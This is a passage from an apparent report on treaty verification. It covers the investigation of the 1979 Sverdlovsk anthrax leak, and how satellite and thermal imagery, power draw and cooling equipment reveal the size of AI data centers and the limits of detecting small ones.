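Bombing does not destroy this kind of evidence, as the Iraqi cloths showed, so if inspectors return, swipes could still show whether anyone had enriched uranium at the new Isfahan plant. However, machines moved there from Natanz or Fordow would bring their old dust with them. Swipes also could not show how much remains of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent that the IAEA estimates Iran had when the attacks began. At 60 percent, that amount would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than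 ten significant quantities. To measure what remains, inspectors would have to find the containers, weigh them and check what is inside.

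## Disease downwind: the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and drifted over the city. Inspectors have to collect uranium dust on site, but much of the later evidence of this leak came from people who had breathed in the spores.

Anthrax is mainly a disease of sheep, cattle and other grazing animals. The bacterium that causes it can survive in soil for years as a dormant spore. People usually catch it through the skin while handling infected animals, and most recover. Infection from eating contaminated meat or inhaling spores is rarer and, without treatment, usually fatal. The disease is not known to spread from person to person.

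Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, is an industrial city 1,400 km east of Moscow. In 1979 it had 1.2 million people and was closed to most foreigners. A military microbiology laboratory stood in the south of the city, in an area called Compound 19. The first patients fell ill on 4 April 1979. By the Soviet count, 96 people caught anthrax over the next six weeks and 64 of them died. Officials vaccinated tens of thousands of residents, police shot stray dogs, and guards at road checkpoints burned uninspected meat.

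The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union had joined, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It allows defensive work that can use the same organisms, such as testing vaccines. So a leak from Compound 19 would not by itself prove that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

### The two explanations

In October 1979, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt heard rumors of a germ accident, and early in 1980 it described an explosion at a military site and about a thousand deaths. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defense minister, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

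In March 1980 the agencies agreed on a joint finding, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. It attributed the outbreak, probably of lung anthrax, to an accident at the military facility, and found a "high probability" that the facility still had an active weapons program. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but thought the evidence of current production was inadequate. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported that the department's spokesman had announced "disturbing indications" of a treaty violation.

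The Soviet government replied that people had eaten contaminated meat. Soviet physicians gave the details on an American lecture tour in 1988, and Meselson (1988) recorded them in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. The physicians said that a processing plant had failed to sterilize a 29-ton batch of bone meal, which went on sale as animal feed on 25 March. They said that livestock began to fall ill four days later, and that owners slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat privately. By their account, almost a third of the intestinal cases were workers at one ceramics factory, which had received infected meat on 8 April. Only one child fell ill, they said, because families saved scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work.

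### Why the meat explanation seemed plausible

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, examined the intelligence for the CIA in early 1980. He was puzzled that new cases in Sverdlovsk had continued for six weeks, because according to textbooks anthrax appeared within about a week of infection. He recalled in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that a cloud of spores soon blows away, while bad meat can sit in a refrigerator. American analysts, who were also puzzled by the timing, supposed that the first victims had inhaled spores and the later ones had eaten meat from contaminated cattle.

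The Soviet explanation also fitted the region's history, since a Soviet publication had recorded 35 outbreaks of animal anthrax there between 1956 and 1968. Donald Ellis, an American physicist who had been working in Sverdlovsk, noticed nothing unusual. This was weak evidence because he arrived in mid-April, when the number of new patients was already falling, and the disease struck only about one resident in 15,000.

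The US government also had a credibility problem as an accuser. In the early 1980s, it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, but investigators, including Meselson, later found that charge unsubstantiated.

Meselson told Statecraft that his 1988 article only reported what the Soviet doctors had said, and that he had no strong belief either way. But the article also called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and said the American version needed an objective review.

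Meselson had been trying to visit Sverdlovsk for years. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence* lists a proposal he sent in July 1983. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner soon afterward, and his contact in Moscow wrote that he could not invite Meselson. Meselson met Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986 but did not reach Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Finding the victims

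By then the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues pieced together the cases from other sources during that visit and a second one in August 1993 (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

| Source | What it provided |
|---|---|
| Official list for paying compensation to families | Names, birth years and home addresses of 68 people who died |
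| Household interviews | Movements of 43 people on the list and 9 survivors |
| Grave markers | 61 names that were also on the list, and 5 markers with no readable name |
| Pathologists' notes | 42 autopsies that found anthrax; 41 of the dead were on the list |
| Hospital lists | About 110 patients screened for anthrax; 48 had died, 46 of them on the list |
| Full medical histories | 5 survivors |

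Russian officials had compiled the first list from KGB records, and a member of parliament gave the team a copy. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed the interviews to learn where each patient had worked or spent the day. Two local pathologists, Abramova and Grinberg, had hidden notes and preserved tissue from their autopsies, including samples from between the lungs that showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

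The official list included 98 percent of the people in the autopsy notes and 96 percent of those recorded as dead on the hospital lists, so it probably missed few victims. The main gap is Compound 19, where the team did no interviews.

The study covered 77 patients, of whom 66 died and 11 survived. The 66 dead were 65 of the 68 people on the list and one unidentified man. The other three on the list were excluded because their preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax. The death toll was close to the Soviet figure of 64 and far below the émigré newspaper's figure of a thousand.

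### How the map and the wind pointed to 2 April

The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. It mapped day workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on vacation at their homes. Of these 66, 57 were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running south-southeast from Compound 19 to the city limit. The team also counted three others who worked outside the strip but lived in it, for a total of 60. Counting people by either address inflates the total, so 57 is the fairer figure. Of the other six patients, three, including a truck driver, had jobs that might have taken them into the strip.

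Five of the patients lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. According to a diary, the classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. If they were infected at the base, it must have happened during the day, no earlier than 2 April. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April.

An airport 10 km east of the ceramics factory recorded the wind every three hours. On 2 April, the wind blew along the line of cases from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. It did not blow that way again before the first patient fell ill, and for the rest of April fewer than 2 percent of the reports showed wind from that direction. The team had already drawn the line when it looked for a matching wind, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. But the team had only about two days to choose from, and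 the wind matched the line for 15 hours.

Livestock died of anthrax in six villages, all on the same bearing from Compound 19, which extended the line to 50 km. In Abramovo, 50 km away, seven sheep and a cow belonging to several owners died or had to be slaughtered, starting on 5 April. No one in the village caught anthrax. Meselson had noticed in 1980 that four villages named in a Soviet veterinary journal lay in a straight line, but he thought a highway might explain it.

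The wind gives the direction of the line but not the point along it where the spores were released. The study located that point by where the cases began, and the official list includes five residents of Compound 19. Some critics expected far more cases close to the source. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it travels, so it reaches more people even as it thins.

The study could not explain why none of its patients was younger than 24. Older people may be more susceptible, or few young people may have been in the cloud's path. The study also did not establish what the laboratory was doing or why the spores escaped. According to Wampler and Blanton, people involved in the Soviet program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace an exhaust filter. Meselson told Statecraft that he did not know whether the filter story was true.

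### Why meat cannot explain the pattern

People who catch anthrax from meat have a shop, a meal or a household in common, but most of the Sverdlovsk victims were linked by where they were during the day. A shared canteen could explain the cases among the reservists or the factory workers, but not those among the pensioners who lived between the base and the factory. Contaminated meat or feed also wouldn't explain why the outbreak extended 50 km downwind.

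The order of events also doesn't fit the meat explanation. If meat was the cause, animals had to fall ill first, but the first livestock deaths with a documented diagnosis of anthrax came on 5 April, a day after the first human case. Other documents mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April, but the team found no documented diagnosis for either. When the factory's meat arrived on 8 April, at least nine of the people who later died were already ill.

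The best argument for meat as the source had been that new cases kept appearing for six weeks. The textbook figure for how quickly inhaled anthrax causes illness came from very few human cases. Experiments on monkeys, published in 1956 and 1966, had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks and that illness can begin from 2 to about 90 days after exposure. This research could have solved the problem that Meselson and the American analysts had both been working around. In Sverdlovsk, illness most often began after 9 or 10 days, and the last known patient fell ill on 15 May, 43 days after the leak.

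### Admission, denial and the genome

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. As Russia's president, he told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that an accident at a biological weapons installation had caused the outbreak. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause." By September the head of Yeltsin's disarmament committee was publicly doubting that explanation.

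In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the defense ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, denied the leak. He said that no one on the base had fallen ill, which the official list of the dead contradicts. He had also run a computer analysis of three explanations, in which sabotage intended to discredit the laboratory scored highest.

In *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals*, Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve (2001) also argued for sabotage. Meselson's 43-day incubation period is the number of days from 2 April to 15 May, but they said he had taken it from an experiment in which monkeys breathed the air of an American wool mill for weeks. Their other main argument was that the strains of anthrax in the victims came from South Africa and North America.

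That claim drew on a 1998 genetic study of the preserved tissue, which found signs of several strains in different victims. The study relied largely on one variable stretch of DNA, which is a poor guide to where a strain comes from. Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, used more stable markers. They placed one patient's strain in a known subgroup and found a mutation that marked it as a new lineage.

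Sahl, Pearson and colleagues then reconstructed nearly the whole genome of the anthrax bacterium from two victims' tissue in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016). Only about 1.2 percent of the DNA they sequenced came from the bacterium, but that DNA covered 99 percent of a reference genome. The strain's closest relatives were two vaccine strains from Asia, one of them Russian, and most of the other related strains came from animals in Eastern Europe. The researchers found no sign of genetic engineering or of selection for antibiotic resistance.

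This is strong evidence against a foreign strain in those two victims. It does not rule out a mixture of strains in the outbreak as a whole, because the 1998 signs of a mixture came from other victims' tissue. Sahl and colleagues think the Soviet program picked a strain from nature and changed it very little, and sick cattle could have carried much the same genome. The genome therefore can't be used to tell a leak from a natural outbreak, and the case for a leak still depends on the map, the wind and the autopsies.

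### Was American intelligence right by 1980?

The March 1980 assessment correctly identified the disease, month and site, and correctly attributed the outbreak to an accident. It also correctly concluded that the Soviet Union had an illegal weapons program, which Yeltsin later admitted. One could argue that the scientists who insisted on better proof helped a false story remain credible for another decade.

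The agencies deserve most of that credit, but some of their reasoning was poor. They inferred an illegal stockpile partly from the number of victims, which many of the reports they received greatly exaggerated. According to a 1981 Army paper, tens of kilograms of spores must have escaped to cause so many deaths. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated up to 10 kg. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, so even their highest figure was about 10,000 times smaller than the agency's.

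The amount mattered because a laboratory might have a gram of spores for defensive research, but would be unlikely to have 10 kg. William Patrick, a veteran of the American biological weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. Nobody knows how few spores can infect a person, so the amount released cannot be worked out from the number of victims. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program who had moved to the United States, gave clearer evidence about whether the work was legal. He said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

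An outsider in 1980 also had no good way to tell that the agencies were right about Sverdlovsk and wrong about yellow rain, because most of the evidence for both charges was secret. The 1994 study included a map, a list of cases and wind records that other scientists could check.

### How little biological weapons work gives off

This outbreak does well on only one of the five tests for an unavoidable signature, reach, and partly meets two others, contrast and attribution. It fails on necessity because the deaths came from an accident, and the laboratory had worked with dangerous organisms for years without causing any known outbreak. It also fails on containment, since a working filter would apparently have kept the spores in.

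The spores traveled at least 50 km, but the cloud was gone within a day or so. The lasting evidence was in graves, preserved tissue, airport records and people's memories. Most of it was inside a closed city, which is the main reason proof took more than 13 years.

Dozens of cases of inhaled anthrax in one city are highly unusual, even in a region where a few sheep deaths are not. But doctors can rarely tell inhaled anthrax from intestinal anthrax by symptoms alone, so the Soviet government could present the outbreak as a familiar local problem as long as it controlled the autopsy results.

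The pattern of cases pointed to Compound 19 but could not show whether the work there was legal. American officials already knew where the laboratory was. Meselson recalls that a Soviet diplomat once asked him for its coordinates, which the diplomat had to report under the treaty but his own defense ministry would not supply. The secret was the work inside, and official descriptions of it changed. In a declaration published in 1987, the Soviet government said the facility held no disease organisms. Officials there later said they had been developing an anthrax vaccine in 1979, and Yevstigneyev said they had kept only a few ampoules of the bacteria for vaccine tests.

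Biological weapons are harder to detect from outside than nuclear ones because making them takes little material or energy. If Meselson's estimate is right, less than a gram of spores killed 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Bacteria also multiply, so a program can start with a tiny sample and needs no rare raw material that inspectors could track.

After the accident, the Soviet Union built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Soviet leaders were still debating how to hide the weapons program in the last years of the Cold War, according to documents published by Hoffman (2010). The United States did not learn the full extent of the Stepnogorsk plant until 1995, when newly independent Kazakhstan let American scientists in.

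## The power, heat and equipment of large AI data centers

Unlike growing bacteria, large-scale AI work takes a great deal of energy. One H100 chip uses 700 watts, about as much as the average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, because a calculation stores no energy.

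Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, worked out the power needed for a training run on 100,000 H100s. The chips alone take

100,000 × 700 watts = 70 megawatts

The servers also contain ordinary processors and power supplies, and the network needs hundreds of switches. With these included, the total is about 150 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Other estimates are lower. Koopmanschap and Barten assume one kilowatt per chip, which would give 100 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 chips, which would scale to 120 megawatts.

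All of this is IT power, the power used by the computing equipment. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add to it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, catalogs large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* estimates their peak total power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and usually by 1.4 for others. A data center with 150 megawatts of IT power would need 180 to 210 megawatts at its peak.

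### Where the heat goes

The operator can't store this heat for long, because one day's output at 150 megawatts would warm 310,000 tonnes of water by 10°C. The heat has to leave the building about as fast as the chips produce it, so it rates well on necessity and containment, two of the tests for an unavoidable signature.

Air or liquid carries the heat out of the computer halls. Some operators then use cooling towers, which would evaporate about 62 kg of water a second to remove 150 megawatts of heat. Others use air-cooled chillers, which pass the heat to a refrigerant and blow outside air across the coils. If the air warms by 10°C, the fans have to move about 12,000 cubic meters of it a second to remove the same amount of heat. That takes a very large number of fans with open air around them.

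Generating electricity on site adds heat. A simple gas turbine turns only about a third of the energy in its fuel into electricity, and most of the rest leaves as hot exhaust. A site running entirely on such turbines gives off about three times as much heat as one that takes the same power from the grid.

### What the equipment looks like from above

Christina Krawec, a trained imagery analyst, describes this equipment in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026). The study uses ordinary optical images of sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The table combines its descriptions with Epoch AI's.

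| Equipment | Appearance from above | What can mislead an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Main hall | The largest building, usually with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses look similar but have trucks and loading bays around the edges |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with large round fans | Air-cooled condensers can look much the same |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans | Counting the fans takes images with pixels of 30 cm or less |
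| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, close to the hall | The largest sites increasingly have too few to carry the full load |
| Substation | A gray lot with transformers and steel frames | It may serve a neighbor, and in China or the Gulf it may be indoors |
| Gas turbines | Large units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | Many sites take their power from a plant elsewhere |

Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together, because warehouses and factories rarely have all three. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* singles out the chillers as hard to hide.

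Power lines may be easier to hide. According to the treaty proposal, it is unlikely that any large data center now runs on buried transmission lines. But Krawec notes that the cables from a substation to the data hall can run underground. In the 1980s, Iraq buried a power line to a plant with a 175-megawatt substation.

Analysts can also learn about a site while it is being built. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may even show how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold.

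It is harder to tell when the computers start running. In March, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) recorded that four buildings at the Texas site had roofs, but Epoch had not confirmed that they were operating. Epoch put the site's IT power at 421 megawatts then and has since raised the figure to 824.

### From fans to chips

Epoch counts cooling units because they are often the best available clue to a site's power. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that the group needs to know a site's power to estimate its computing capacity and cost, but usually has little direct information about it.

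The first step is to work out how much heat one unit can remove. Epoch compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. The calculation then runs:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

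The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, and the IT overhead covers equipment such as network switches. For one recent Nvidia system, the server and IT overheads together multiply the chips' own power by 1.74. To get the site's capacity in H100-equivalents, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each and divides by the speed of an H100.

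One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from those numbers alone. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard rule.

That match confirms the size of the towers but not how heavily Google uses them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at only 79 megawatts, so Google may have installed far more cooling than it normally needs. Across all the sites Epoch covers, average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

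Product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. The model's estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other sources, but Epoch had used those values to adjust the model, so the comparison is not an independent test. Epoch more cautiously estimates that any given figure for IT power has an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

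Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. Its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

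According to Krawec, Epoch's range for the power capacity of xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity is 300 megawatts. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, Epoch's range corresponds to about 130,000 to 330,000 chips, compared with a published count of 200,000.

Combining sources narrows the range of power estimates. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of the total power per building, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chip numbers. They ran from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

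### Why power alone does not give compute

Google's Omaha site had an estimated 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity in September 2026. Epoch projects that in 2028 it will have 395 megawatts, two thirds more, and 904,000 H100-equivalents, about four and a half times as many. Epoch's timeline shows how much capacity each new building adds.

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added | Watts per H100-equivalent |
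|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 1,980 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1,650 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimated) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 710 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 260 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 200 |

By these figures, the fifth building would do ten times as much computing as the first on the same power, because newer generations of Google's own processors do more calculations per watt. An analyst who knew only the power of a building like these could be wrong about its compute by a factor of ten.

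The last two rows are speculative, because the land for buildings 4 and 5 was still empty when a satellite photographed the site in May 2026. The chip types are also largely inferred, even for existing buildings. When Epoch does not know which chips a data center contains, it assumes they are the ones the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. Epoch gets the power and the dates from the images, and most of the rest from sales and ownership records.

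Sites with similar power can also differ in compute. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* reports that a data center in China had 221 megawatts of IT power, nearly as much as Omaha, but only 123,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is the largest in Epoch AI's catalog by power, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis draws 946 megawatts but has about a third more compute than New Carlisle.

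### Checking a builder's claims at Ajman

In October 2024 Khazna, a large data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman. It said it had broken ground and that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. A free satellite image from 14 October, with 10-meter pixels, supported the claim that work had begun. Krawec could see the outline of the site and a line of disturbed earth, which turned out to be the start of a road.

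On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. Builders were still working on the foundations in late May and June, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. By mid-November the roof was well advanced.

Krawec acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures." But the original opening date was also unrealistic, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. In April, Khazna gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase, which fits the images much better.

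The case shows that cheap images can test a public claim about progress. This worked because Khazna had said what it was building and when it would finish. An image from May 2024, before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, which could have been the start of almost any construction project.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

The local chamber of commerce made the Colossus project public at a press conference in June 2024. The grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. Residents were the first to notice them, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The center campaigns against the turbines and represents groups that oppose them.

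In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. On 9 April the center had the site photographed from the air, and the pictures showed 35 turbines. Krawec writes that xAI already had permission for 15 by then, but according to the center's timeline, the county did not issue the permit until July.

The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the turbines were running. An ordinary photograph could not show how many were running, so the center arranged a second flight with a thermal camera on 24 April. Gas Outlook (2026) reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, but it is unlikely that 18 or more had just been switched off.

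The Shelby County Health Department's position in August 2024 was that temporary turbines did not need a permit, according to the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). The NAACP, a civil rights organization that appealed against the department's decisions, says the department relied on a federal exemption for "nonroad engines," a category that typically covers construction equipment. The county approved the permit for 15 permanent turbines in July 2025. In a statement quoted by WREG, xAI welcomed the decision and promised emissions controls that would make the plant "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country," but did not mention the turbines it had already been running.

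The county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot in December 2025. A month later, in a passage quoted by the NAACP, the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources, not as nonroad engines. That statement undercuts the county's interpretation, but it is not a ruling against xAI.

Accounts also differ on why xAI removed the extra turbines. The law center says xAI removed them after receiving notice of a lawsuit in June 2025. But according to the Memphis Flyer, the chamber of commerce had said in the spring that some would be removed because the project had reached full operational capacity. Krawec counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October, within the limit of 15.

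A similar dispute followed across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines to power Colossus 2. Neighbors complained about the noise in November 2025, which the law center calls the first public sign that turbines were running there without a permit. The state approved a permit for 41 turbines in March 2026. In April the NAACP sued, alleging that xAI was operating 27 turbines illegally (Earthjustice, *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*).

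Turbine exhaust is a much weaker signature than heat or noise. The law center cites a study that used NASA data and found 3 percent more nitrogen dioxide after the Memphis site opened. Traffic and other industries produce the same gas, so an analyst would have learned very little from a rise that small without the photographs.

The substations at Colossus were easier to interpret. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image that labeled an existing substation as 8 megawatts and a planned one as 150 megawatts. Krawec saw a third substation about the same size as the planned one and inferred that it would add another 150 megawatts. The utility planned to supply that same additional amount, for a total of 300 megawatts.

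### Thermal images from orbit

Ajman's 100 megawatts, spread over its planned 100,000 square meters, is about 1,000 watts per square meter. That is three times Bernstein's figure for morning sunlight on the roofs of the Portsmouth enrichment plant, but a sixth of the heat per square meter that the plant released at full capacity. Most of a data center's heat leaves through its cooling units, so a thermal camera needs enough resolution to distinguish them from the roof.

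The British company SatVu sells images with 3.5-meter pixels. In December 2025 it released one of a data center at Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed which chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active and which were dormant (SatVu, 2025). The company described the image as revealing "near-real-time activity." But *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, reports that SatVu's first satellite most likely took the image in 2023, before failing in December of that year.

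The site was also a bitcoin mine, probably one that uses 700 megawatts. That is about as much as 470,000 H100s would use, including their servers and network. An analyst could not tell from the site's heat alone whether the machines inside were mining bitcoin or training AI models.

The following month, SatVu told investors in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images could show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. This is plausible, since idle chillers should look colder than working ones. But SatVu was selling the service, had no working satellite in orbit at the time, and gave no dated example of a data center it had seen start up. It also promised monitoring "regardless of weather," which an infrared camera can't provide because clouds block its view.

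SatVu's second satellite launched on 30 March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents its first published images, which show a Cuban refinery, an Indian refining complex and an Australian gas plant. The company says it photographed the Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the production of fuel from domestic crude. An independent test on data centers would need images of many sites with known start dates, including some that were finished but idle. Krawec lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

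Coarser thermal data are easy to overinterpret. Masley criticizes a study that used NASA measurements to claim that data centers warm the land by 1°C as far as 4.5 km away. A simple calculation supports his doubts. If 150 megawatts of heat were spread evenly over a circle of that radius, it would add 2.4 watts per square meter, less than 1 percent of the morning sunlight at Portsmouth. Replacing fields with roofs and asphalt would also warm the surface, even with the computers off.

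### How much can images tell?

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing used for AI, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. As Krawec summarizes their case, images do not readily show how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use.

Epoch's later work has weakened the last of these points. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to tell a 100-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one, provided the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly. The objection about chip type still holds, as the Omaha figures show, and nobody can calculate the number of chips from the power without knowing their type.

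Krawec accepts that images cannot show the chips, but argues that they can still be used to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Krawec also worked on Epoch's satellite annotations, so the study is not an outside review of Epoch's method. How much the disagreement matters depends on what an agreement would limit. Images could help enforce a ban on new large data centers, but a cap on total compute would also require records of who bought which chips.

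Images are even less useful for finding sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of the power used by data centers went to work other than AI, so most of the data centers a search turned up would not have been used mainly for AI. Krawec thinks it may not be feasible to identify even very large data centers without already knowing where they are.

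Epoch has found some data centers in satellite images when it already knew roughly where to look. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of one county, found a large area of cleared land, and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

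Epoch estimated that its catalog covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Most of its leads come from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and many of its details come from permits that builders have to file. Elon Musk has posted about both Colossus sites. These companies were competing for customers and investors, and few had reason to hide a building. In Memphis, the site's address was public, and the dispute was over how many turbines were running there.

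## How small or well hidden a data center must be to escape notice

A government breaking an agreement on AI would have good reason to hide its data centers and might also keep them small. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well the usual search methods would work as facilities shrink from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 100. They compared the cooling equipment that manufacturers sell for each size with US government surveys of commercial buildings, and drew on one earlier test with satellite images, but did not run a search themselves.

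Researchers conclude that analysts can find most data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Analysts cannot rule out hidden data centers of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | What resembles it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large groups of cooling towers or chillers | Bitcoin mines, smelters, other data centers | Detectable; difficult to hide, but not impossible |
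| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Bitcoin mines, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital campuses | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Hard to distinguish |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Mid-size commercial buildings of many kinds | No distinguishing feature |

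Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so they usually belong to big buildings. In the US survey, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Computers equivalent to 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters, and a group of cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small. A 1-megawatt data center has no cooling towers. At 0.1 megawatts, the computers fit in a 12-meter shipping container, and the air-conditioning units outside look like those on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

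Only 3 percent of small buildings have a cooling tower, but small buildings are so common that this clue still leaves many to check. A country with a million of them would have 30,000 with a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten use a narrower clue, a group of tall towers standing on the ground rather than a small unit on a roof, but they give no figure for how many small buildings have such a group.

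### One test with satellite images

The limit of 10,000 is based largely on the *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer for recognizing data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

The paper does not report how many large sites the sample contained, or how often the program mistook some other building for a data center. The perfect score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of large sites. If there were only ten, a program that detects 80 percent of large sites would find all ten about one time in nine. The four misses are weak evidence too, since a program that detects half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The test also provides no information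 about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure comes from a single analysis, which is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but not to establish the smallest site anyone could find. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish. Their caution is reasonable, but whether a detection program could search a whole country depends mostly on its false alarm rate.

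### Too many similar buildings

In the earlier screening example, with five illicit sites among 1,000 candidates, only 31 percent of alarms pointed to an illicit site. The world has roughly 1,000 data centers above 10 megawatts, though that estimate probably misses some company-owned and Chinese sites.

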